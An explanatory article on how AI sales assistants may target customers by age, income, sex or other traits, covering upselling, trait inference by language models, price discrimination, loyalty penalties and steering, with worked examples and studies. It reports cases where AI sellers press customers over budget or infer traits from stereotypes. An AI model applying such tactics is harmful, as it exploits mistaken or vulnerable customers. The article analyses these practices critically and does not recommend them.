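# How AI Sales Assistants Should Behave When Demographic Traits Predict Willingness to Buy

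## Optional products, AI sellers and why a trait predicts buying

An AI sales assistant is a program that talks with a business's customers, answers their questions and tries to sell to them. Most current ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The operator is the business that deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions. The customer is the person chatting with the assistant, who normally cannot see those instructions. Much of what assistants sell is optional, such as a warranty, an upgrade, travel insurance or a spare battery. A customer can decline an optional product and still get what they came for.

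Customers respond differently to such offers, often according to age, wealth or sex. An assistant that is told to sell and has records of past sales can learn those patterns and press hardest on the groups that tend to buy. That might be ordinary salesmanship, unfair discrimination or the exploitation of people who are easily persuaded. Which it is depends in large part on why the group tends to buy, and the seller usually doesn't know.

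Willingness to buy is the probability that a customer accepts an offer the assistant makes, and willingness to pay is the highest price at which the customer would buy. At a price of $120, a group's willingness to buy is the share of its members whose willingness to pay is at least $120. Both can change. For example, a customer who has just heard about spilt coffee and dead hard drives may be willing to pay more for a repair plan than one who hasn't.

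### What sales assistants do

The simplest AI sellers add a well-timed suggestion. ChatBot's *Grow every cart with the perfect add-on*, for example, is a ready-made skill for an operator's assistant. When a customer has a product in the cart, the assistant recommends one accessory, bundle or warranty, explains why it fits the purchase and tags the chat as an upsell.

Gorgias' *Shopping Assistant explained* describes an assistant that tracks the pages a shopper views, the contents of the cart and, for shoppers who sign in, past purchases. The assistant uses this information and the chat to estimate how likely the shopper is to buy, and it updates the estimate during the conversation. The operator chooses a selling style. On "Educational", the assistant asks questions and lets the shopper lead; on "Promotional", it brings up products and discounts earlier and uses stronger calls to action.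 Gorgias' *Change AI Agent's sales settings (beta)* describes a "persuasion level" slider in a beta version, whose top setting, "Assertive", had the assistant stress urgency to close sales quickly. Gorgias lists behaviour among the assistant's signals, but not age or sex.

AI sales assistants have increased sales in trials. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments at a large cross-border online retailer, where a chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% over a control group with no live help. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a vendor's trial of its own sales agent on 100 live websites with 14.8 million visitors. Revenue per visitor rose by 10% compared with no agent. On the 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the agent went on to buy, book or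 become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Each conversation with the agent cost 1.8% as much as one with staff.

Tannenbaum's company trained that agent partly on pairs of seller messages from similar points in real conversations. The training favoured the message that came before a stated intention to buy, a booking or a lead over the one that came before the customer stalled or left. This kind of training rewards well-timed pressure as well as clear answers. The company used separate examples to teach limits, such as not making claims that the catalogue doesn't support.

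Research agents go further and build a profile of the customer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Personalized Conversational Sales Agents*, made an agent called CSI that updates its profile after every message and uses it to choose its next move, including its persuasion strategy. They tested it on language models playing shoppers with set budgets, and measured how often the shopper accepted a recommendation and what share of the accepted items cost more than the budget. For electronics, the profile barely changed the acceptance rate (50.1% without it, 50.3% with it), but the share of accepted items that were over budget rose from 50% to 79%. For clothing, both figures rose. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion in dialogue, includes a separate analyser that predicts the client's profile from the first few messages, and persuasion succeeds more often with it.

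*From Simulation to Strategy* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines demographic traits directly. Its sales agent succeeded with 46% of simulated teenagers, 61% of adults aged 20 to 45 and 54% of the elderly. The researchers then had the agent favour different topics depending on the customer's occupation. Success meant only that the agent got the customer to state an interest. A language model played every customer, so the age gap may reflect how that model portrays teenagers more than how teenagers shop.

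An assistant can vary four things from one customer to the next: the price, the product it offers, its wording and its persistence.

- Price often moves through discounts. Gorgias lets the operator decide when the assistant creates single-use discount codes, and on the "Generous" setting any sign of hesitation is enough. The customer who hesitates then pays less than the one who doesn't.
- Changing which product the customer sees or hears recommended, while each product keeps its price, is steering. An agent that guesses at a customer's wealth can steer by the guess.
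- Wording covers what the assistant stresses and how. *SmartSalesBench* (2026), a test for sales agents, has one character who sells phones as part of an aspirational identity and another who relies on authority and urgency.
- Persistence is how long the assistant keeps at it. The *SmartSalesBench* characters each have a pressure level and a schedule that runs from discovery through pitch and objection handling to a soft close and a final offer.

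Differences in wording and persistence are the hardest for an outsider to notice, because every customer can still see the same catalogue at the same prices.

### The laptop protection plan

Suppose a shop sells laptops, and its assistant can offer a protection plan with each one. The plan sells for $120, and repairs under it cost the shop $45 on average, which leaves a margin of $75. Each pitch also costs the shop $12, because some customers find it annoying and shop elsewhere. Shoppers over 65 accept 30% of the time, and everyone else 12%.

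| | Over 65 | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 12% |
| Expected margin per pitch | $22.50 | $9.00 |
| Cost of annoyance per pitch | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Net gain per pitch | $10.50 | −$3.00 |

If a group accepts with probability *p*, a pitch to one of its members earns the shop an average of 75*p* − 12 dollars, which is zero when *p* is 12/75, or 16%. A profit-maximising seller therefore pitches only to groups above 16%, so only the older shoppers hear about the plan. Nobody at the shop dislikes old people or wrote a rule about age, and an assistant that learns from sales records would arrive at the same policy without being asked to.

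It isn't obvious which group is worse off. Out of every 100 older shoppers, 70 hear a pitch for a plan they don't want, while 12 out of every 100 younger shoppers would have bought the plan but never learn that it exists. The shop is shortchanging its younger customers if the plan is a good buy, and targeting its older ones if it's a bad one.

The example uses a realistic margin but an unrealistic age gap. Abito and Salant (2018), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, studied about 45,000 purchases at a large US electronics retailer between 1998 and 2004. They roughly estimate the margin on television warranties at 62% to 73%, and the laptop plan in the example has a margin of 62.5%. But households with a head over 50 bought a warranty with 29.3% of products, compared with 28.0% for households with a younger head. Income predicted buying much better, with the lowest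 income group taking the warranty 34.3% of the time and the highest 25.3%.

### Four reasons a group says yes more often

The most innocent reason a trait predicts buying is that the group needs or likes the product more. An older shopper may want an extended warranty because nobody at home can fix a laptop. Some people also dislike the thought of a surprise bill. In *How do people value extended warranties?*, Huysentruyt and Read (2010) surveyed buyers and found that the "peace of mind" people expected from a warranty predicted purchase better than anything else in the survey.

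Having more money can have the same effect, because $120 for a little less worry may seem trivial to someone who can easily afford it. Older people in the United States tend to have more savings to fall back on. In 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 71% of adults aged 60 or over had savings set aside to cover three months of expenses, compared with 37% of those aged 18 to 29. But money can't fully explain who buys warranties, since the poorest households bought the most at the retailer Abito and Salant studied.

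People also buy because of mistakes or pressure. Abito and Salant estimate that the retailer's customers treated a 5% chance of failure as if it were 13%. In an experiment with about 1,000 people, participants who received no information put a television's chance of failing at about 14%, nearly three times the true rate. Telling people the true rate roughly halved the median amount they would pay for a warranty. When Abito and Salant modeled the market as if customers knew the real odds, warranty sales and profits fell by more than 90%.

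The same records offer some evidence of how much a salesperson adds. After adjusting for differences between households, products and dates, customers had a 12% chance of buying the warranty online and a 29% chance in the store. That gap is almost as wide as the one between the two age groups in the laptop example, but it comes from how the shop sells, not from the customer's age. Only about 1% of the purchases were online and customers weren't randomly assigned to a channel, so the figure is suggestive at best. Abito and Salant note that a salesperson in a store has the buyer's attention and can press for a quick decision, which is harder on a web page. An AI assistant gives online sellers back some of that attention and ability to press.

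The last reason a trait may predict buying is that past treatment left the group with fewer alternatives. A customer with a credit card can skip the repair plan and borrow if the laptop breaks, but the plan may be a sensible purchase for someone whom lenders turn away. In 2025, 54% of Black applicants for credit in the United States were refused or offered less than they had asked for, more than double the rate for White applicants, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed survey reveals cracks beneath stable surface of US financial health*. The customer's need is real, but the shop may be profiting from the effects of unfair treatment.

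### Why sales records cannot tell the reasons apart

Suppose the $45 of expected repairs comes from a 9% chance of a single $500 repair. Four customers could each buy the plan at $120 for a different reason.

| Reason | Chance of failure the customer believes in | What a failure would cost the customer | Extra paid for comfort | What the plan seems worth | What it is worth at the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
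| Need | 9% | $1,400, because work stops without the laptop | $0 | $126 | $126 |
| Means | 9% | $500 | $80 | $125 | $125 |
| Mistake | 25% | $500 | $0 | $125 | $45 |
| Fewer alternatives | 9% | $1,400, because no lender will advance the $500 cheaply | $0 | $126 | $126 |

The shop's records show four sales at $120. Three customers got something worth the price to them, and the fourth, who was mistaken, paid $120 for something worth $45. The shop cannot tell from acceptance rates how many buyers were mistaken, and the 16% rule does not take that number into account.

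Abito and Salant face a formal version of this problem. They show that, for any one product, many combinations of risk aversion (dislike of uncertain losses) and misjudged odds would produce the same willingness to pay, because more of one makes up for less of the other. They get around this by comparing products that fail equally often but cost different amounts to repair, since risk aversion and misjudged odds affect willingness to pay differently as the repair bill grows. This method requires assumptions about how people choose, as well as failure rates from outside the shop, which they took from *Consumer Reports*. Their experiment offers a more direct check, which is to tell customers the true odds and see who still buys. Of the customers in the table, only the mistaken one would then decline. Even this test would not separate need from a lack of alternatives, because that requires knowing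 the customer's history.

The chatbot trials have the same limitation. Fang and colleagues found that the retailer's AI tools raised sales most among newer, less active and lower-spending customers. These customers may have needed information most, or they may be the most easily swayed by polished text, and the researchers say they cannot tell which from their data. They report that return rates and customer ratings did not get worse. That is some reassurance about a product like shoes but very little about a warranty, because most buyers never have a claim and so never find out whether they misjudged the odds. At the retailer Abito and Salant studied, customers returned only about 3% of warranties while keeping the product, yet the pair estimate that the warranty market left consumers worse off than if it had not existed.

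A plan with a 62.5% margin can still be a good buy for some customers. In the Federal Reserve survey, 30% of US adults said they could not cover a $500 expense from their savings. For some of them, a broken laptop means lost shifts, missed coursework or an expensive loan on top of the repair. At a 9% chance of failure, the plan pays for itself once the full cost of a failure passes about $1,333. That is a lot for a laptop, but someone who works on one could lose that much. An assistant that tried to protect poorer customers by not mentioning the plan would therefore sometimes keep a useful product from the people with most reason to want it.

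Selling only to older shoppers also gets this wrong. Judging by savings, the people least able to afford the repair are probably concentrated among the young and the poor. Only 21% of adults with family incomes under $25,000 had three months of expenses saved. The 16% rule leaves most of these people out because it selects shoppers who are likely to buy, and need is only one of the reasons people buy.

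### Statistical discrimination

The laptop shop is practicing what economists call statistical discrimination, the unequal treatment of groups by someone who lacks information about individuals and relies on the group's average instead. Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) developed the theory to explain hiring. Employers cannot know in advance how productive an applicant will be, so they judge partly by the record of the applicant's group. In the theory, statistical discrimination raises a seller's profit compared with treating the groups the same, whereas taste-based discrimination comes from prejudice and lowers it.

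The theory also indicates roughly when the trait stops mattering. Suppose a customer makes a remark that is *k* times as common among people who would accept the plan as among people who would decline it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of acceptance by *k*. Older shoppers start at odds of 30 to 70 and the others at 12 to 88, and a pitch is worthwhile once the odds exceed 16 to 84.

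A worried question about spills might have a *k* of 3, which raises the older shopper's probability to 56% and the younger one's to 29%, so the assistant pitches to both. "Just the laptop, please" might have a *k* of one third, which lowers the probabilities to 12.5% and 4%, so the assistant pitches to neither. Age changes the decision only when *k* is between roughly 0.44 and 1.4, meaning the customer hasn't said anything very telling. In that range, the assistant pitches to the older shopper but not the younger one, even if they say exactly the same words.

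Better information about individuals therefore makes the group average less useful. But the average can also go out of date without the assistant detecting it. If the assistant never offers the plan to shoppers under 65, it collects no new answers from them and can't find out if their acceptance rate rises to 20%. The average also reflects past selling. If human staff used to push the plan harder on older shoppers, part of the 30% acceptance rate comes from that pressure, and an assistant that learns from those records will attribute it to age.

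### How well models infer traits and willingness to pay

All of this assumes that the assistant knows which customers are over 65. Operators often have no age field in their data, and removing one may achieve little if the assistant can infer age from the conversation. How well language models infer a trait depends on the trait and on how much text they have.

Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran the largest test on real conversations in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They gathered the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed the messages in which people stated traits such as their age or gender, and asked the open model Llama 3.3 to guess those traits from the rest. They scored the guesses by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases.

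| Trait | Model's F1 | F1 from always guessing the commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket (four brackets) | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The model's errors were uneven across groups. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over and classified about half of the women as men. In its written explanations, it associated technical questions with men and contemporary interests with young people. An assistant that relied on this model could not carry out the laptop shop's policy, because it would mistake an older shopper who talks knowledgeably about processors for a young one. Income was also hard to infer. In a subgroup of 212 Indian users, the model reached an F1 of 0.56 from chats and 0.62 from Google searches. Llama 3.3 is well behind current models, and Zaman and Garimella say stronger models might infer more.

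Language models can guess a buyer's gender from past purchases, but only moderately well. *The LLM Wears Prada* (Luca, Beneduce and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the Amazon purchases of 3,449 Americans, about 270 items each. The F1 scores for gender fell between 0.67 and 0.70 in a sample split almost evenly between men and women. The models relied on stereotypes, linking tools and electronics with men and cosmetics and kitchenware with women. Instructing them to avoid bias lowered the scores by only 0.008 on average, so an operator who adds this instruction to an assistant shouldn't expect it to stop the guessing.

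However, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that the model Kimi could not reliably guess users' traits from conversations in the PRISM dataset. Except on gender and English proficiency, it did no better than always guessing the most common group. For age, it scored 50.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for the constant guess. Zaman and Garimella's results may differ partly because their model could read a user's entire history. A customer asking about a laptop provides only one short conversation, so an operator who can add past orders and browsing is better placed to infer traits.

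An assistant may not need the trait if it can estimate willingness to pay directly. Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested this in *When Agents Shop for You*, using AI agents as both buyer and seller. They used customer descriptions ranging from a graduate student on a very tight budget to a serious audiophile, and assigned each a target between $50 and $500 for the most the customer would pay. The buyer agent received a description that mentioned no price and discussed headphones with the seller agent for up to four turns. A third agent then read the transcript and estimated the most the customer would pay. On average, the estimates rose by one dollar for each one-dollar increase in the target, with a typical error of $48.

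Removing every mention of occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts made little difference, and the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. The buyer agent revealed information about the customer through how it shopped, such as whether it hesitated over a $40 price difference between two models. When buyer agents were given a dollar budget and told to keep it secret, the estimates rose by much less, about 21 cents per dollar.

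However, no human shoppers took part, and a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer and the seller and read the transcripts. The researchers set the targets by their own judgement of what each character would pay. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can recover the price bracket a description suggests, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same with a real person typing for themselves.

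## Charging different groups different prices

An operator whose assistant can estimate what a customer would pay may be tempted to set the price by that estimate. Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges customers different prices for reasons other than the cost of serving them. The term is neutral and includes student tickets at a museum. An insurer price discriminates if it adds a higher margin for drivers who won't shop around, but not if it charges reckless drivers more because they claim more, since those claims are part of the cost of insuring them.

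Economists sort the practice into three degrees, a scheme they credit to Arthur Pigou, who wrote about it in 1920.

- In first-degree price discrimination, each customer pays the most that he or she would be willing to pay.
- In second-degree price discrimination, the seller offers everyone the same menu, such as a bulk discount or a basic and a premium version, and customers sort themselves.
- In third-degree price discrimination, the seller divides customers into groups by something it can observe, such as age or postcode, and sets a price for each group.

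In practice, personalised pricing is third-degree price discrimination with very small groups, because no seller knows exactly what each person would pay. The discount codes that Gorgias' assistant can give hesitant shoppers work in much the same way, except that any shopper can learn to get one by hesitating.

Charging groups different prices raises profits only if customers can't resell the product to each other and can't easily buy it elsewhere. A laptop protection plan meets both conditions fairly well, because it covers one machine and the shop offers it just as the customer is about to pay.

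### The pricing rule

When a seller raises a price, it earns more on each unit it still sells and loses the margin on the units it no longer sells. Profit is highest where the two effects balance, which happens when

(p − c)/p = 1/|e|

*p* is the price and *c* is the cost of supplying one more unit, so the left side is the share of the price that the seller keeps as margin. *e* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. It is negative because sales fall, and |e| is its size without the minus sign. If a 1% price rise cuts sales by 2%, |e| is 2 and the margin should be half the price. If it cuts sales by 4%, the margin should be a quarter of the price.

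A seller that can tell two groups apart applies the rule to each and charges more to the group that reacts less to price. The profit-maximising price doesn't depend on why that group reacts less. Its members may be rich, need the product today, or not know that the shop next door charges less.

### Two groups, two verdicts

Suppose a spare battery costs a shop $20. At a price of *p* dollars, 100 − *p* customers in group A buy one, and so do 60 − *p* customers in group B. If the shop charges everybody the same price, it sells 160 − 2*p* batteries and makes a profit of (*p* − 20)(160 − 2*p*), which is highest at $50. If it can charge each group a different price, its most profitable prices are $60 for A and $40 for B. These prices obey the rule. For group A, a 1% rise from $60 is 60 cents, which reduces the number of buyers from 40 to 39.4, a drop of 1.5%. So |e| is 1.5, and the $40 margin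 is 1/1.5 of the price.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, added up over all of them.

| | One price | Separate prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to A | $50 | $60 | +$10 |
| Price to B | $50 | $40 | −$10 |
| Batteries sold to A | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Batteries sold to B | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Shop's profit | $1,800 | $2,000 | +$200 |
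| A's consumer surplus | $1,250 | $800 | −$450 |
| B's consumer surplus | $50 | $200 | +$150 |
| Total welfare | $3,100 | $3,000 | −$100 |

The shop sells 60 batteries either way, but with separate prices, ten of them go to B customers who value a battery at $40 to $50 instead of A customers who value one at $50 to $60. The average difference in value is $10, which over ten batteries accounts for the whole $100 loss. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) recounts Pigou's finding that separate prices always lower total welfare when both demand curves are straight lines and a single price would serve both groups. If the curves bend, separate prices can raise total sales, and welfare may then rise.

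Now suppose group B is poorer or less interested, so that its demand is 40 − *p*. The shop's best single price is $60, and nobody in B buys at that price. To sell to B, it would have to charge everyone less than $40, and it would lose far more on A than it gained on B. If it can charge B separately, it sets a price of $30 and sells B ten batteries. The shop earns an extra $100, B's customers get a surplus of $50, and nobody is worse off, because A's customers still pay $60.

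So the conclusion about separate prices depends on demand, and a modest change in demand can reverse it. With A as above, a shop charging a single price stops selling to B once the most anyone in B would pay falls below about $53. A shop that has only charged one price will rarely know its demand that precisely.

### How far the outcome can vary

Both examples take the groups as given. A seller with detailed data can divide its customers in countless ways, and Bergemann, Brooks and Morris worked out what all the possible divisions could do. In the version they published in 2015, they prove that for a monopolist selling a single product, some division of the customers will produce any split of the gains that respects three limits:

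- Consumer surplus is not negative, since nobody has to buy.
- The seller earns at least as much as it would from its best single price.
- Total welfare is no greater than it would be if everyone who values the product above its cost got one.

In the first battery example, the shop must earn at least $1,800 and total welfare can't exceed $4,000. Customers could therefore get between $0 and $2,200, compared with $1,300 under the single price.

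Customers can gain when a seller learns more about them. Suppose ten customers want something that costs nothing to supply. Four would pay $50 and six would pay $100. The best single price is $100, which earns $600 and leaves customers with no surplus. Now suppose the seller can identify a group made up of the four low payers and four of the high payers. In that group, a price of $50 earns $400 from eight buyers and a price of $100 earns $400 from four, so the seller loses nothing by charging $50. The other two high payers still pay $100. The seller still earns $600, but all ten customers buy, and the four high payers in the group save $50 each. If the seller had instead learned exactly what each customer would pay, it would have earned $800 and left customers with no surplus.

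In *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, Kuwahara (2026) found a mistake in one of the original paper's supporting propositions, but the main theorem stands.

The theorem shows that a grouping that helps customers is possible, but a seller has little reason to choose it. The grouping works only if the seller cannot tell the four lucky high payers from the low payers beside them. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company holding the data might arrange this for consumers' benefit, for instance under pressure from regulators. A shop's own assistant, which learns from sales, would tend to move towards the $800.

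### Personalised prices in the field

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports two experiments from 2015 that tested personalised prices on real customers of ZipRecruiter, an online service that helps employers fill jobs. The customers were small businesses rather than households.

In the first experiment, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten monthly prices, assigned at random, from $19 to $399. ZipRecruiter normally charged $99. Doubling the price to $199 reduced sign-ups by only about a quarter, and Dubé and Misra estimate that |e| was 0.33 at $99. The pricing rule would then require a margin of three times the price, which is impossible, so $99 was much too low to maximise profit. Because an extra customer cost the company almost nothing, the most profitable price was the one at which |e| reaches 1, estimated by their model at $327.

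The model also produced a price for each business based on its registration answers, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits on offer. These prices ranged from $126 to $6,292. Dubé and Misra predict that personalised prices would raise profit by 19% and cut consumer surplus by 25%, compared with charging everyone $327. But 63% of the businesses would pay less than $327, and the losses would fall on a minority who would pay much more.

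The second experiment tested the predictions on 5,315 new prospects. Revenue per prospect was $22.57 at a price of $99, $37.79 at $249, and $41.59 with personalised prices that ZipRecruiter capped at $499. The gap between the last two figures is only borderline significant (p = 0.069), though it is close to what the model predicted. The cap reduced the predicted loss of consumer surplus, relative to the $327 price, from 25% to 2%, while the company kept a profit gain of about 8%.

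People often cite the finding that most customers pay less under personalised pricing, but this depends on which price is used for comparison. Every personalised price in the model was higher than the $99 ZipRecruiter had been charging. Most businesses paid less only in comparison with a price of $327, which the company didn't adopt. It raised its price to $249 instead, and compared with that, the capped personalised prices reduced consumer surplus by 11%.

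Dubé and Misra also tried 62 combinations of data the company might use. All of them left customers as a whole worse off than a single price of $327. Giving the company less data didn't reliably help, since some restricted sets left customers worse off than the full set did. A rule against using one trait to set prices may therefore protect people from unequal treatment without saving customers money overall.

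### Prices by race, sex and postcode

Car dealers have long set prices customer by customer, with a human estimating what each would pay. Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, sent 38 testers to bargain for 306 cars at 153 dealerships around Chicago. Two testers, one of them a white man, visited each dealership separately and bargained for the same model. The testers were about 30, wore similar clothes, followed the same script and told the dealer they had their own financing.

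| Tester | Dealer's average profit on its final offer | Difference from white men |
|---|---|---|
| White men | $564 | |
| White women | $657 | +$92 |
| Black women | $975 | +$411 |
| Black men | $1,665 | +$1,101 |

The difference for white women could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer the white man received was better than the final offer his partner got after bargaining. Only five of the testers were black men, so the size of their gap is less certain than the fact that there is one. *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres, 1995) describes an earlier Chicago test in which black women did worst, with markups more than three times those of white men.

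Ayres and Siegelman find little sign that prejudice was the main reason dealers quoted higher prices to groups that are poorer on average. Black testers did no better at black-owned dealerships or with black salespeople, and salespeople spent less time with white men than with the other testers, though testers heard openly hostile remarks about race or sex in about 4% of tests. There is more evidence that dealers were guessing at what customers knew and how easily they could shop around. Dealers opened at the full sticker price with 9% of white men and 29% of the other testers, and were over 2.5 times as likely to ask the other testers how they had got to the dealership. Ayres and Siegelman also cite a survey in which 61% of black respondents thought the sticker price wasn't negotiable, compared with 31% of white respondents. They conclude that the data don't strongly support any single explanation.

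They also point out that a dealer can have reason to quote a group higher prices even if its average willingness to pay is lower. Suppose everyone in one group would accept a markup of $500. In another group of 100 people, 85 would accept at most $200 and 15 would accept $2,000, which averages $470. A markup of $200 earns the dealer $20,000 from the second group, while a markup of $2,000 earns $30,000 from the 15 who accept it. The dealer therefore starts high with everyone in that group, including the 85 who would pay least. The example is plausible because some dealerships may make half their profit on a tenth of their sales.

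Offers to scripted testers can differ from the prices real buyers pay. In *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination*, Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso found in a large set of actual sales that black and Hispanic customers who bought offline paid about 2% more than others. Differences in income, education and search costs accounted for 65% of that premium, and they found no evidence that dealers were using race itself as a statistical signal. The gap is much smaller than the one in the Chicago offers, perhaps because many real customers refuse a bad offer and leave. Someone who asks an AI assistant for a single quote doesn't have that protection unless they check the price elsewhere.

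A seller can also charge racial groups different prices on average without looking at race. In 2015, the test-preparation company The Princeton Review asked visitors for a ZIP code before quoting a price for online tutoring. The same package cost between $6,600 and $8,400 depending on the code, according to ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review*. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin explain how the reporters matched the quotes to census data for 26,892 areas. Asians were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live where the company quoted one of the higher prices, and people in high-income areas were about twice as likely as others.

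Wealth doesn't explain the racial gap, because the gap was wider in areas with below-average incomes (2.2 times) than in richer ones (1.4 times). Residents of one ZIP code in Flushing, New York, which was 70.5% Asian with a median household income of $41,884, saw the highest price, while residents of affluent parts of Dallas saw the lowest. The company told ProPublica that it charged one price throughout New York City and that its prices followed local costs and competition, including what local tutors charge. If costs explain all of the differences, this isn't price discrimination in the economist's sense, though families in Flushing still faced the highest price. Whether such a pattern is unlawful is a separate question. The analysis compares quoted prices across areas and doesn't cover sales or individual customers.

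### Do personalised prices help poorer buyers?

Defenders of personalised prices often argue that they help people with less money. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby for technology companies, makes this case, and it has four steps:

1. Sellers can tell, at least roughly, which customers would pay less.
2. Those customers tend to be poorer.
3. Sellers use the information to offer them a lower price than they would otherwise get.
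4. A dollar saved is worth more to a poor customer than a dollar lost is to a rich one.

Sellers can probably tell which customers would pay more, though imperfectly. Even with all its registration data, ZipRecruiter would have captured only 30% of the profit available to a seller who knew exactly what each customer would pay. Alavi and Nozari's experiment with simulated shoppers suggests that sellers could learn more from a chat than from a form. CCIA adds that an uncertain seller often prices below its best guess to avoid losing the sale, which would make its errors favour the customer.

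Whether people who would pay less get a lower price depends on what price it is compared with, as at ZipRecruiter, and on whether a single price would have kept them from buying. In the first battery example, B's customers get a discount at A's expense. The second is the favourable case because they get a product they would otherwise have gone without.

Separate prices can then still do good because a dollar is worth more to the poor, but it may have to be worth much more. In the first battery example, A's customers lose three dollars for every dollar B's gain. If only customers count, a dollar must be worth more than three times as much to B's customers as to A's before separate prices do good. If the shop's profit also counts, at the same rate as A's money, a dollar must be worth more than about 1.7 times as much. Dubé and Misra made a similar adjustment with two measures that give extra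 weight to customers who get little out of the service. Personalised prices were about 1% better than a single price of $327 by one measure and 39% better by the other. But a customer may get little out of a service because they hardly need it, not because they are poor.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people with low willingness to pay are poor. CCIA argues that the ZipRecruiter result is good for shoppers "on tighter budgets or with less urgent needs". But the buyers were businesses, and although smaller ones tended to get lower prices, that is weak evidence about households. Evidence about households often suggests the opposite. The poorest households bought warranties most, and car dealers made their worst offers to groups with lower average incomes. ProPublica also cites a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* finding that the office-supplies retailer Staples varied its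 online prices, apparently by how far the customer lived from a rival's store. People in lower-income ZIP codes saw the higher prices. They had fewer shops to choose from, which made them less sensitive to price.

### When people pay more out of desperation or error

Suppose the groups in the battery example switch places, so that A is people who need a battery today and have no car to reach another shop, and B is well-off gadget buyers with three shops nearby. Separate prices still leave A $450 worse off and B $150 better off, but now the poorer group is paying for the richer group's discount. Giving more weight to a poor customer's dollar could justify separate prices before the switch, but now it strengthens the case against them.

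Poor information changes this calculation because consumer surplus treats each buyer's willingness to pay as what the product is truly worth to them. Suppose that A's customers all overestimate the battery's worth by $30. At $50, 50 of them buy and believe they are $1,250 better off, but subtracting the $30 error for each buyer leaves them $250 worse off. At $60, 40 of them buy, and they are $400 worse off. Separate prices therefore cost A's customers another $150. B still gains $150 and the shop $200, so total welfare rises by $200, because ten batteries go to people who don't overvalue them instead of people who do.

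An operator who judged its prices by total welfare would approve of this, even though the mistaken customers would be better off buying nothing at either price. Correcting their mistake would help them more than either pricing policy. Total welfare is therefore a poor guide to whether customers are getting a fair deal on a product like a warranty, where much of the demand seems to come from buyers misjudging the odds.

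### The loyalty penalty

British insurers widely offered new customers a low first price and raised it at each renewal, so long-standing customers paid more than newcomers for the same cover. This practice is known as price walking, or the loyalty penalty.

The pricing rule shows why charging renewing customers more is profitable. People taking out a new policy are usually comparing quotes, while many who already have one let it renew without looking. Suppose a policy costs £240 a year to provide, and |e| is 6 for new customers and 2.5 for renewing ones. The most profitable prices are then £288 and £400. The renewing customer is no riskier and needn't be richer. The insurer has learned from years of renewals that this person doesn't switch, and the reason could be illness, trust in the company, trouble with comparison websites or a busy life. A renewing customer on a small pension can end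 up paying for the discount a well-paid customer gets by switching every year.

The charity Citizens Advice complained to regulators about companies charging loyal customers more than new ones, calling the practice a "systemic scam". In May 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers in Britain, confirmed a ban on it for home and car insurance. Insurers may not charge renewing customers more than they would pay as new customers, but may still charge more for a higher risk. Several American states, including Maine and Vermont, have also restricted insurers from basing prices on customers' reluctance to switch.

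A single price normally falls between the two old ones, so the ban raises prices for people who used to switch every year. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, took a milder approach in 2019, when it got several broadband companies to let customers whose contracts had run out sign a new contract on the same deals as new customers. Switchers can keep their low prices under that arrangement, but customers who never get in touch may go on paying the old rate.

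The insurance rule compares two prices, which a regulator can check. Nobody has to find out why a particular customer stayed, which sales records can't show. An assistant that gives a discount only to customers who hesitate or threaten to leave creates a small loyalty penalty within a single conversation. The same kind of comparison would reveal it, by checking whether the customer would have paid less if they had made more fuss.

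## Showing different customers different offers at the same prices

A shop that cannot charge different groups different prices for the same battery can get the same result by selling it under two names at different prices. In the first battery example, the most profitable prices were $60 for group A and $40 for group B. Suppose the shop puts identical batteries in two boxes, a "Standard" at $40 and a "Pro" at $60, and its assistant recommends the Pro to group A and the Standard to group B. Every customer can see the same catalogue at the same prices. But if customers follow the recommendations, the shop still earns $2,000, and customers in group A still pay $20 more than those in group B for the same battery.

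Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, call this price steering. The term also covers showing two people the same products in a different order. Online shops can steer easily because they often sort results by something vague, such as "Best Match", instead of by price. The travel site Orbitz once ranked expensive hotels higher for people using Apple computers, but dropped the practice after a month. Hannak and colleagues also found Expedia and Hotels.com steering some visitors towards more expensive hotels as part of an experiment the sites were running, so steering doesn't have to depend on who the customer is.

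A customer steered away from the Standard can still find it by scrolling down, whereas a customer given a personalised price can't avoid it by looking around the same shop. An assistant makes the steered customer less likely to find the Standard, because it may name only one or two products and give reasons for choosing them.

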